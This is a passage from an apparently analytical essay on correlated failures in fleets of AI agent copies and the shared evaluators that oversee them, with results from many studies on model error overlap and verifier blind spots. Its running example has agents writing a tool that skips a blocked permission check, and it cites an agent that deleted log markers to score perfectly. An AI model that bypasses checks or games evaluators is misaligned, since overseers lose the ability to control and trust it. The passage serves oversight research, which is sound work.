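Only one firm can hire a given candidate, but if one copy of an agent adopts a modification, the other 999 can adopt it too. No copy has to take its second choice, so the loss Kleinberg and Raghavan describe disappears. Suppose the three candidates are instead three modifications, only one of which is useful. If every copy adopts the top choice of the more accurate shared evaluator, each has a 60.2% chance of getting the useful one, compared with 57.1% if each copy has its own evaluator.

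The spread of outcomes differs between the two setups. With the shared evaluator, there is a 39.8% chance that none of the 1,000 copies gets the useful modification. With 1,000 independent evaluators, the number of copies that get it is almost always close to 571. The company could then compare the copies' results and install the best-performing version everywhere. Real evaluators would not be fully independent, so their advantage over a shared one would be smaller.

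Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject most objections to monoculture but consider a failure to explore perhaps the most compelling one. They model people who repeatedly choose between two options with unknown success rates and always take the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people stop trying it, so its record never recovers. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period, a population with one shared record is more likely to misidentify the better option than one split into groups with separate records. Their proof covers choices that anyone can copy, as in the fleet. A fleet that always adopts the top-scoring modification follows the same rule, so it may never retry a good modification that did badly in its first trial.

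A fleet that shares one record of results could still deliberately retry options it knows little about, so sharing results is not the problem here. Hedden and Raghavan worry that users of a commercial service would resist being experimented on for the benefit of later users. But a company that owns the whole fleet can have some copies run the less promising modification for a week.

The hiring theorem does apply when a fleet has a limited number of places to fill. Suppose the company can thoroughly test only two of the three modifications. If it takes the top two from the evaluator's list, the useful one is among them 87.6% of the time. If it takes the top one and then ranks the remaining two again with an equally accurate but independent evaluation, the useful one is included 90.4% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan likewise advise a hiring committee with two posts to meet again and make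 a new ranking before the second hire, provided their first condition holds.

The conflict of interest doesn't carry over so easily to a fleet with one owner. Rival firms adopt the algorithm because each gains at the other's expense, whereas a single owner can choose what is best overall. The conflict could return if the owner rewards each team for its own agent's results. Copies may also choose alike without any incentive to do so. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calls this "primary" monoculture and distinguishes it from "strategic" monoculture, in which systems respond to an incentive to coordinate. In its experiments, language models with no incentive to agree or disagree made much more similar choices than people did.

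### What a single system saves

In 2007 the US Air Force was about to put virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers, and asked a group of experts whether this was dangerous. The workshop report by Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, in Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, recommended going ahead. The experts believed that most weaknesses came from mistakes in setting up machines. Specialists can get one configuration right, but when every machine is set up differently, some are almost certain to be wrong.

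The report also warned that once those mistakes were gone, attackers would turn to flaws in the software itself, which every machine would share. It proposed keeping one program but randomising details such as where each copy stores things in memory, so that an attack designed for one copy fails on most others. A failed attack usually crashes the program, which is a poor result for a system that has to stay up. Diversity was also risky, because machines on a network often trust one another, and an attacker needs to compromise only the weakest of them to get in.

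Suppose each evaluator has a 5% chance of containing a serious gap. If 1,000 agents share one evaluator, there is a 5% chance that a gap exposes all of them. If the company instead uses ten independent evaluators for 100 agents each, the chance of at least one gap rises to about 40%, but each gap exposes only 100 agents. The average number exposed is 50 in both cases. Ten evaluators are better if the company can cope with 100 unsafe agents but not with 1,000. One evaluator is better if a single unsafe agent can do as much damage as 1,000, for example by leaking a password that every service uses.

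The 5% isn't fixed, either. A team testing one evaluator can spend ten times as long on it as on each of ten, and find gaps it would otherwise have missed. A single repair then protects every agent. But a faulty repair reaches every agent just as quickly, so operators often release updates in stages.

Uniformity can also improve decisions if the shared system draws on many sources. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms hiring from 1,000 candidates. Either all firms used the same noisy estimate of each candidate, each firm used its own, or all firms used the average of those separate estimates. The shared average did best in every case, with the separate estimates close behind and the single shared estimate further back. With the average, every decision used all the information, while a firm with its own estimate used only a small part of it.

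Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is always practical, since someone has to produce the separate estimates. Averaging also does not remove errors that all the sources share.

### What it takes to make errors differ

An evaluator that sorts proposed changes into safe and unsafe is a classifier, and a company could train several in the hope that one catches what another misses. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines how well this can work when all the classifiers are trained on the same dataset. It measures the "conjunctive error", the probability that all k classifiers are wrong about the same input.

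The straightforward method is to train each classifier on separate data. If one classifier gets an input wrong with probability q = 10%, three classifiers trained on independent samples of the same size all get it wrong only 0.1% of the time, but together they need three times as much data.

Cohen and colleagues prove that for some problems, any method needs an amount of data that grows in proportion to log(1/γ) to bring the conjunctive error on a particular input down to γ. This is because the classifiers may all be missing the same information. Suppose one kind of unsafe change makes up 1 in 1,000 examples. A training set of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case nothing in the data distinguishes that kind of change from a safe one. Training more classifiers on the same 1,000 examples doesn't reduce that chance. Reducing it to 0.1% takes about 6,900 examples.

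Other errors come from chance events inside the training process, such as the order in which the program goes through the examples. Training again on the same data can then help. Cohen and colleagues show this for learners that are pointwise replicable. With such a learner, two training runs that use the same random choices but different samples of data give the same answer on any particular input, except with probability ρ. If q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of datasets, k runs with fresh random choices all fail with probability at most

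(2q + √ρ)^k.

With q = 5% and ρ = 0.01%, the chance that three runs all fail is at most 0.13% on at least 99% of datasets. The guarantee does not cover the other 1%, and adding more runs does not make that 1% smaller.

Consistency between datasets helps to produce different errors because it rules out the case in which a bad dataset misleads nearly every run. The remaining mistakes depend on the random choices, so they can differ from one run to the next. But the data that replicability requires grows roughly with 1/ρ², which is 100 million in this example. Unless a developer needs replicability for some other reason, Cohen and colleagues recommend dividing the data instead.

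Training two classifiers on separate halves of the data can be worthwhile even when no more data is available. If the class of rules under consideration contains a perfect one, the worst-case guarantee against both classifiers failing together is better than the guarantee against failure for a single classifier trained on all the data. Each of the two may be less accurate than the single classifier, so the benefit depends on the operator acting when either one flags a problem.

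Most developers today start from a pretrained model and train it further, which reintroduces a common cause of failure. Suppose a pretrained model has a 10% chance of being weak on a certain kind of input. Classifiers built on a weak model fail on that input 90% of the time, and classifiers built on a sound one fail 1% of the time. Three classifiers built on independently pretrained models have a 0.1% chance of all failing. If all three start from the same pretrained model, the chance is 7.3%, even if each is further trained on its own data. As Cohen and colleagues note, repeating only the later training cannot in general repair a weakness in the pretrained model.

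## Shared priors: how often related models make the same mistake

Agents built on the same pretrained model tend to inherit its weaknesses, but copies of one agent have much more in common. Training shapes how a model reads instructions, chooses a repair and decides what to check, so every copy starts with the same assumptions and tendencies, which are their shared prior. Models from different companies also share part of this prior because their training data overlap.

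In the fleet of a thousand coding agents, suppose the release guide says that a release "should" pass a permission check, and the model interprets this as advice. Any copy that reads the guide will probably interpret it the same way. When the check blocks a release, many copies will first think of the same modification, such as a tool that skips the check after a failed attempt. A copy that reviews its new tool before submitting it may test only whether releases now go through, and never try a release that the tool should stop.

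Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains why the same model tends to make a mistake and then miss it in review. If a model is prone to writing a certain flawed pattern, it probably rates that pattern as correct, so it is also unlikely to flag it. Let b(x) be the probability that the agent introduces a flaw in task x, and t(x) the probability that the reviewer misses the flaw. If the two act independently on any given task, the share of tasks in which a flaw gets past both is

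E[b(x)t(x)] = E[b(x)] × E[t(x)] + Cov(b(x), t(x)).

Multiplying the agent's average flaw rate by the reviewer's average miss rate leaves out the covariance between them. Suppose that on 90% of tasks the agent introduces a flaw 1% of the time and the reviewer would miss it 10% of the time. On the other 10% of tasks, these rates are 20% and 80%. The agent's average flaw rate is then 2.9% and the reviewer's average miss rate is 17%, so multiplying them gives an estimate that a flaw gets through on 0.5% of tasks. The true rate is 1.7%, because the reviewer misses 58% of the flaws the agent introduces.

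Ghanem proposes comparing how often a reviewer misses the agent's own flaws with how often it misses flaws from an unrelated source. In the example, the reviewer misses 58% of the agent's flaws and 17% of the others, a ratio of 3.4. Nobody has yet measured this ratio for a group of related models that write, defend and attack the same software, but researchers have measured how often related models fail on the same task.

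### Programs written separately

In the classic 1986 experiment on shared mistakes, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students at two universities write the same program without communicating. The program had to decide from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same team later traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometric calculations.

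*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeats the experiment with AI. The researchers gave the original specification to 23 models running in five agent systems and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed an entry test of 200 random cases, the same kind of test used in 1986. Of those 48, 27 never failed on the million inputs that followed.

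The joint failures came from the other 21 programs and were almost four times as many as independence predicted. Those 21 programs form 210 pairs, and in 121 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. That number is possible only if 16 of the 21 had the same set of failures. Identical failures occurred across all three languages and between different agent systems.

The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that covers them. For the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1), a circle of radius 5 is enough, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Some other failures came from the specification, which did not say which of two ways to compare angles a program should use. The two can give different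 answers because of rounding. Several models could choose the same method because they share a prior or because they all received the same wording.

The researchers also tried majority voting with every trio of the 48 programs. Voting reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131, and 68% of the trios never failed. It eliminated the errors of one program that had failed 10,469 times by itself. But the trios that did fail did so on about 416 inputs on average, and none failed on more than 419. The group of 16 would produce this pattern, since any two of its members can outvote a correct third program.

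### Several programs from one model

The replication ran each combination of agent system, model and language only once, so it compares different agents rather than copies. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested copies directly in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models write five solutions to each of 224 programming-contest problems in every combination of five languages and three prompts. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, ran the rest on about 30 more, and simulated majority votes among three or five of them.

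Voting that mixed programs from different models brought 44% of the improvement in reliability that it would have brought if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the figure was 27% with three programs and 24% with five. In three-program votes, every one of the twelve models gained more from being combined with other models than with itself.

Varying the prompt made little difference, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. Votes among programs from a single prompt scored 0.41, compared with 0.44 for mixed prompts. Giving copies different instructions may therefore not lead them to make different mistakes. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest size a problem allows, where the gap between same-model and different-model pairs roughly doubled.

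Two programs can contain the same mistake but fail different tests, so counting the tests they both fail can miss it. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, yet most had the same fault. They relied on totals such as the dimensions of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged within it. Eleven of the 34 came from one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. In a fleet, two modifications that break different services could likewise come from the same misunderstanding.

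The contest problems had clear specifications and one correct behaviour, which should have made misreadings rarer than in ordinary software work. But the twelve models did not include the largest systems of 2026, and the stronger models in the test shared fewer failures with other models, though they still tended to repeat their own.

### The same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests let researchers compare far more models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched 33% of the time. On a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, with 349 models and usually ten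 options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

Kim and colleagues then looked for features that made two models agree more. On the Hugging Face data, a shared base architecture added 7.6 percentage points to agreement on errors, and a shared developer added 6.6, with accuracy and other features held constant. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. More accurate models agreed more often on their errors, including models from different companies with different architectures.

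Models with different names and developers can also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models. A company that bought one as an independent check on the other would have gained almost nothing on these questions.

### Two agents on one mission

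Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested what happens when an operator replaces one model and leaves everything else alone, which leaderboard data cannot show. They preregistered their hypotheses and main analysis. One agent worked on a mission and handed its result to a second agent. The missions were retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Ordinary code, not a model, scored both agents.

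The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B. The second ran the same model, a smaller model from the same company (Ministral 8B), or a model from Google (Gemma 3 12B). Each combination completed 6,000 missions.

| Second agent's model | Second agent's failure rate | Both failed, when at least one did | Second failed after first failed | Second failed after first succeeded | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
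| Same model | 37% | 90% | 92% | 1.4% | 784 |
| Different model, same company | 51% | 74% | 97% | 21% | 131 |
| Different model, different company | 37% | 79% | 87% | 6% | 107 |

With two instances of the same model, at least one agent failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of those, an overlap of 90%. If the agents had failed independently at the same rates, the overlap would have been about 24%.

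The odds ratio divides the odds that the second agent fails on missions where the first failed by the odds that it fails on missions where the first succeeded. If the two agents fail independently, the ratio is 1. Unlike the overlap, the odds ratio does not fall merely because one agent fails more often than the other. Ministral failed on almost every mission where the first agent failed, but it also failed on 757 that the first agent completed correctly, which lowered the overlap in its row.

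Bhardwaj and colleagues predicted that the association would be strongest for the same model, weaker for another model from the same company, and weakest for a model from another company. Changing the model weakened the association, but also changing the company made no consistent further difference. They chose the odds ratio as their main measure for this comparison only after seeing the results, but their registered measure was also lower for a different company's model than for the same model. They tested only one substitute from each company, which is too few to conclude that the company never matters.

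When one agent hands work to another, both can fail without sharing a weakness, because a bad result from the first makes the second's job harder. A secondary experiment therefore gave each mission to three agents separately, and none saw another's work. Two agents with the same model still had an overlap of 83%, compared with 62% and 64% when one of them ran a substitute model. Another pair ran Mistral Small throughout, and its overlap stayed between 83% and 85%. If something else had changed between the conditions, such as the mix of missions, that pair's overlap would probably have changed too.

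The 83% overlap between copies may be higher than usual, because the experiment used a low sampling temperature of 0.2, which makes repeated runs of a model more alike. Models from different companies also overlapped heavily without a handoff, at 64%. Much of that overlap could come from missions that were hard for every model.

### The same first idea

These tests concern mistakes, but a fleet can also become uniform because its copies prefer the same acceptable answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and scored how similar the lists were. Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated texts score near 0. In 79% of cases, the average similarity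 among one model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8, although the settings allowed considerable randomness.

For comparison, answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison is too easy, because two answers to one request naturally share a topic and a format. They looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas and found that 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, compared with the 61% that Jiang and colleagues had reported for all pairs under one of their settings. Some repetition remains after this correction, but less than the original comparison suggested.

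Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted answers by content. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. Averaged over the models, two answers from the same model would therefore both use the river at least 65% of the time. However, time was the least diverse of the twelve topics they tried, by their measures of variety within a model.

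Nobody has a reliable human baseline for these requests, so it is unclear whether models' answers are less varied than people's. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and people might use it just as often. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, they suspected that language models had written most of them. An operator with a thousand copies needs to know how many of them will start from the same idea, which doesn't depend on what people would do.

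Prompts that demanded originality reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified, but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas. Metaphors are also very different from code, where there may be only a few sensible repairs. The line-editing proposal in the Darwin Gödel Machine may have kept recurring because of a shared habit or because it was a good idea.

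### How much agreement to expect

Correlations between models' mistakes also need a baseline. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that the errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. All forecasters' errors on a question therefore include the same outcome, which raises their correlation. Suppose two forecasters each pick a random number between 40% and 60% for every question, and half of the events happen. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.99, even though they know nothing about the events and have no connection with each other.

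The 60% agreement on HELM has a similar problem, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If 75% of wrong answers to each question went to one option, 15% to another and 10% to the third, two independent models would choose the same wrong option on 59.5% of the questions they both got wrong. Not all real questions are this skewed, but random guessing is a poor baseline for the errors of independent models.

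Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, developed this into a general objection. Nikhil Garg is also an author of the study by Kim and colleagues, and Manish Raghavan is one of the two authors of the hiring theorem. They reanalysed both leaderboards with a standard model from educational testing:

P(model j is right on item i) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the ability of model j, dᵢ makes the item easier or harder for every model, and aᵢ determines how strongly the item separates able models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. Each answer option counts as a separate item, so the formula can account for tempting wrong options. Jo and colleagues subtracted these predicted probabilities from the actual results and measured the remaining correlation.

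The models appeared strongly correlated when the analysis held difficulty constant across items. Letting difficulty vary removed most of the correlation on both leaderboards and made it slightly negative for some pairs.

This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because the analysis has to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the data has the same weakness, the items that expose it look hard. Jo and colleagues showed this with OpenAI's models, which seemed almost unrelated when analysed alone. Correlation among them appeared as the researchers added models from other companies.

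They found the same with 40 random forests, which are programs that combine many decision trees. They had trained the forests to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The forests seemed uncorrelated when the analysis included only them, but their correlation emerged once it also included other kinds of predictor and, finally, artificial predictors with independent errors.

A flexible enough adjustment for item difficulty can explain away any agreement between models. Jo and colleagues prove that for any pattern of joint results, there is a set of hidden conditions under which the models count as independent. For example, the hidden condition can be the complete list of the models' results on an item. Given that list, each model is certain to succeed or certain to fail, so learning one model's result adds nothing about another's. An analyst therefore has to decide, on grounds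 other than fit to the data, which differences between items count as ordinary difficulty.

For HELM, Jo and colleagues could not determine whether the models were nearly independent or too similar for the method to detect their dependence. The Hugging Face data gave a clearer result. When they allowed for two kinds of ability, the models formed two groups that corresponded to their developers and model families. Neither overall accuracy nor strength in particular subjects explained the groups. Jo and colleagues concluded that there is some real monoculture among the Hugging Face models.

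### What holds for a fleet of copies

The objection concerns why joint failures happen and doesn't change how many there are. Suppose each copy of a model fails 90% of the time on a hard tenth of its tasks and 1% of the time on the rest. Two copies that work on the same randomly chosen task both fail 8.1% of the time, but multiplying their overall failure rates gives only 1.0%. Controlling for difficulty removes the correlation, but both copies still fail on 8.1% of tasks, and an operator who plans for the worst day needs that figure. The explanation matters when the operator chooses a remedy, because another model would help only if it handled the hard tenth better.

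The joint failures in the 1986 experiment and its replication are therefore real, but shared training did not necessarily cause them. Hard geometry and an unclear specification could have misled programmers with little else in common. Kim and colleagues' 60% is even weaker evidence, because tempting wrong options could produce most of it. Such options may also explain their finding about accuracy, since two accurate models are both wrong mainly on the hardest questions, and those may be the ones where a single wrong option attracts every model.

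Comparisons between related and unrelated models on similar tasks are more reliable, since hard tasks affect both groups. Two results come from such comparisons: the effect of a shared architecture or developer in the leaderboard data, and the fall in the odds ratio from 784 to 131 or 107 when Bhardwaj and colleagues replaced the second agent's model. However, the replacement models also differed from the original in ability, and the experiment did not separate that difference from the effect of sharing a model. Nogueira and colleagues found an effect in the same direction for all twelve of their models, both strong and weak, so ability is less likely to explain the whole effect. Their calculation treats a problem's tests as equally hard, so 0.27 probably exaggerates how far one model's programs are from independence. Unequal tests alone are less likely to explain the gap between 0.27 and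 0.44.

The last two experiments are the most relevant to a fleet because they include repeated runs of one model. Most of the other evidence compares different models, which should have less in common than copies do. An operator who estimates difficulty only from the records of a fleet of copies will tend to find that the copies fail independently, so the estimate needs to include some results from unrelated models or from people.

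The agents compared in these experiments worked on the same or similar tasks, and none rewrote itself. The high overlaps apply most directly when many copies face one problem at the same time. Nobody has yet measured how often a thousand copies in that position would submit the same unsafe modification. Researchers could easily get a first estimate by giving a few hundred copies the same blocked release in a test environment and counting how many write a tool that skips the check.

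## Errors that a shared evaluator lets through

If a few hundred copies each wrote a tool that skips the permission check, the evaluator would determine how many kept it. An evaluator can let such a tool through by chance, in which case checking again helps. It can also have a gap that lets the tool through every time.

### Random errors and blind spots

A random error comes from chance in the evaluation, such as the sampling in a model's answer. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a checker that returns the wrong verdict one time in four. If an operator calls it three times independently and follows the majority, the verdict is wrong about 16% of the time.

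The benefit depends on how the operator combines the verdicts. If one acceptance out of three is enough, an unsafe change gets through 58% of the time. Letting an agent resubmit rejected changes has the same effect as this rule, and with enough attempts the agent will almost certainly succeed. If all three verdicts must be acceptances, an unsafe change gets through only 1.6% of the time, but a safe one is rejected 58% of the time.

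A blind spot is a class of unsafe changes that an evaluator accepts every time. If the test tasks never include a release that should be stopped, the tool that skips the check will always pass. Most test suites return the same verdict whenever they run on the same program, so almost all their errors are of this kind. A model can behave the same way. In a small pilot study reported in *Pramāṇa*, Kadaboina (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 review 100 programs with planted bugs three times each, at a setting that removes most of the randomness from its answers. The three verdicts on each program were always identical, so the model missed the same two bugs whether the rule required one, two or three votes.

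*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) covers both kinds of error in one model. Each unsafe change has its own probability α of passing a check, and repeated verdicts on that change are independent. The chance that an unsafe change passes k checks is then the average of α^k over all unsafe changes:

E[α^k].

Suppose the evaluator's chance of approving an unsafe change, α, is 10% for 99% of unsafe changes and 100% for the other 1%. A single check lets 10.9% of unsafe changes through. If errors were independent across checks, five checks would let through 0.109^5, or about 0.0015%. The actual figure is 1.001%, and more checks cannot bring it below 1% because the evaluator approves the same 1% every time.

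A blind spot also limits how much confidence an acceptance can give. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that, if the evaluator's errors are independent of the proposer's, an acceptance multiplies the odds that a proposal is good by the share of good proposals accepted divided by the share of bad ones accepted. An evaluator that accepts 95% of safe changes and 5% of unsafe ones multiplies the odds by 19, and two independent checks multiply them by 361. If every check shares a blind spot that covers 1% of unsafe changes, the odds can't be multiplied by more than 100, however many checks are run. An operator can keep random error within a risk budget, but can remove a blind spot only by changing the evaluator.

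### A thousand agents and one gap

A rare blind spot may never matter to a single agent. Suppose one unsafe proposal in 100,000 passes every time and the evaluator rejects all the others. An agent that submits 100 independent unsafe proposals finds the gap with probability

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100 ≈ 0.1%.

A fleet of 1,000 such agents submits 100,000 unsafe proposals, so the chance that at least one agent finds the gap is

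1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 63%.

None of the agents has become more dangerous, and none has to be trying to get past the evaluator. So if a company watches one agent through its 100 proposals and sees the evaluator accept nothing unsafe, it has learned very little about the fleet.

The 63% figure applies only if all the proposals are independent. Copies with the same prior tend to repeat one another, so the fleet tries fewer distinct proposals and is less likely to find the gap. But if the fleet does find it, many agents find it at the same time.

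| Distinct unsafe proposals | Agents submitting each one | Chance that any gets through | Average number accepted when any gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

In every row, the fleet adopts one unsafe change on average. The top row is a frequent nuisance, since the company can probably repair one or two services, while the bottom row is a rare event that reaches every service at once.

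Another assumption behind the table is that the evaluator is no more likely to miss the agents' most common mistakes than any others. That is doubtful if the agents and the evaluator share a prior. Suppose the evaluator always misses a certain kind of unsafe proposal, and 1% of the agents' unsafe proposals are of that kind. An agent that makes 100 independent unsafe proposals then has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and on average about 634 of the 1,000 agents would. The overlap between the mistakes the agents make and those the evaluator misses can therefore matter more than the size of the fleet.

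### Why the best score is partly error

Operators often rank proposals and keep the one with the highest score. A score is the proposal's true value plus an error. Even if the errors average zero over all proposals, they average above zero among the winners, because a positive error helps a proposal win. If 1,000 proposals are equally good and their scores have normally distributed errors, the highest score is too high by 3.2 standard deviations on average. With ten proposals, it is too high by 1.5.

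Real proposals differ in value, so some of the winner's lead is genuine. If true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, the average share of the lead that comes from error is

σₑ²/(σₑ² + σᵥ²),

where σₑ is the standard deviation of the errors and σᵥ that of the true values. The share is half when the two are equal. When true values vary only a third as much as errors, it is 90%. This may happen once a fleet has used up the easy improvements and the remaining proposals are all about equally good.

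Testing the winner again on new tasks corrects for random error, which often removes much of its lead, but it doesn't correct a lead that comes from a blind spot in the evaluator. The agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment that deleted the log markers got a perfect score, and would have got one again if retested. When a fleet searches 1,000 proposals for the highest score and installs the winner on every agent, any mistake behind that score spreads to all of them.

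Choosing any proposal the evaluator accepts has a similar limit. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which one model generates solutions until another accepts one. As the number of attempts grows, the chance that the final solution is correct approaches the verifier's precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct. In tests on 144 pairs of models, the improvement predicted from this limit was closer to the actual improvement with ten attempts than with three.

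Precision, the share of accepted proposals that are good, depends on how hard the task is. Suppose the evaluator accepts 95% of good proposals and 5% of bad ones. If half of all proposals are good, its precision is 95%. If only 1% are good, its precision falls to 16%, so most of the proposals it accepts are bad. More attempts make it more likely that something is accepted, but they do not raise precision.

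### Acceptance given error

The false acceptance rate isn't a fixed property of an evaluator, since it depends on which unsafe changes the agents propose. For a fleet, the relevant quantity is

P(evaluator accepts | agent erred),

measured on the errors these agents really make. An evaluator can catch nearly all randomly planted defects and still miss the ones its own model tends to produce. Overall agreement between the agent and the evaluator is a poor substitute, because two accurate models agree most of the time simply by being right.

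*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that work through a command line. The agents checked their own completed solutions more than 99% of the time. When a check reported an error, there was one in 93% of cases. But many incorrect solutions also passed, so a pass was much weaker evidence that a solution was correct than a reported error was that it was wrong.

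Lu and colleagues compared self-checking with checks by other models, using 37 models and nine benchmarks. Checks by a model from another family improved results the most, and self-checks the least. Models that were better at solving the tasks accepted more of the wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly fewer of those from other families.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested whether models accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors. Six models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged the same collection of the six models' wrong answers without knowing which model had written each one. A model might accept its own errors because it is lenient with all answers, or because its errors convince every judge. After adjusting for both, the odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer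 was its own. A judge that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 37% and 68% of its own. This test is close to the comparison Ghanem proposed for software reviewers, which would use code.

### Judges that favour similar models

An operator might avoid self-checking by choosing a judge with a different name, but the judge can still be similar to the agent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine judges mark the answers of 39 models to questions that had known solutions, which the judges could not see. They measured the similarity of a judge and a model separately, from multiple-choice versions of the questions:

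similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A value of 0 means the models agree no more often than that, and 1 means they always agree.

Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Some of this correlation arose because the more similar models were often more accurate. With accuracy held constant, it was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right against 41%.

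The similarity measure treats all questions as equally hard and all wrong options as equally tempting, so it is open to the objection that Jo and colleagues raised about correlated errors. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to address this in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* by estimating each question's difficulty from other models' answers, then measuring how often a pair of models failed together beyond what that difficulty would predict. They gave more weight to failures on easy questions, because two able models are less likely to fail on them.

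One study examined 18 models from six families and used three of them as judges. For each model, it calculated how far a judge's precision on that model's answers fell below the judge's overall precision. This shortfall tended to be larger for models that shared more unexpected failures with the judge. The rank correlation was 0.51 on a set of law and business questions and 0.44 on mathematics problems, even though the estimates of shared failures came from biology and psychology questions.

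This association is sensitive to the method. Without the extra weight on easy questions, the correlations were only 0.29 and 0.03. Differences in ability could also explain part of the result, because a model that is wrong more often tends to have lower precision with any judge.

Not every judge favours its own work. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own open-ended answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. Some models rated themselves higher and others lower, with differences from −38% to +90% on one benchmark. Preferring one acceptable answer to another is also different from accepting a wrong one. The medical-image result is more direct evidence for a fleet, because every answer in that comparison was wrong.

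### Visible defects that two models accepted

Evaluators can also miss a defect when they have the evidence for it. For *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) built a system in which AI agents configure network routers. Before the system declares a job finished, it collects observations from the routers into a dossier. A model assesses whether the dossier supports the claim that the job is done, and fixed rules then make the final check. The job counts as finished only if it passes both checks.

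To test the models' assessment, the researchers made four altered versions of each of six sound dossiers. One version contained an outdated snapshot. Another attributed an output to a command that was not on the approved list. In the third, a later observation contradicted an earlier one, and the fourth presented a monitoring summary as raw device output. The system's fixed rules didn't cover these defects, so all 24 altered dossiers satisfied them and only the models could catch the defects.

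Two related OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all 24 altered dossiers. Each model assessed every dossier three times in separate calls and gave it the same verdict each time, as one would expect from a blind spot. A simple rule-based checker rejected all 24 and accepted the six sound dossiers.

The researchers wrote the checker for exactly these four defects, which gave it an advantage, and it would not recognise a fifth. The 24 dossiers also contain only four kinds of defect, so they are much weaker evidence than 24 unrelated failures would be. The researchers did not test an unrelated model for comparison, and such a model might have accepted the dossiers too. Still, an operator who counted the two models' agreement as independent confirmation would have been wrong about all 24 dossiers.

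In longer tasks, agents often seem to ignore evidence of errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These percentages are uncertain because a model did the analysis without a systematic human check.

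### Updates that look identical

In other cases the evidence that would reveal the problem never reaches the evaluator. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) gives a limit for any evaluator that relies only on evidence the agent can see:

false rejection rate + false acceptance rate ≥ 1 − TV.

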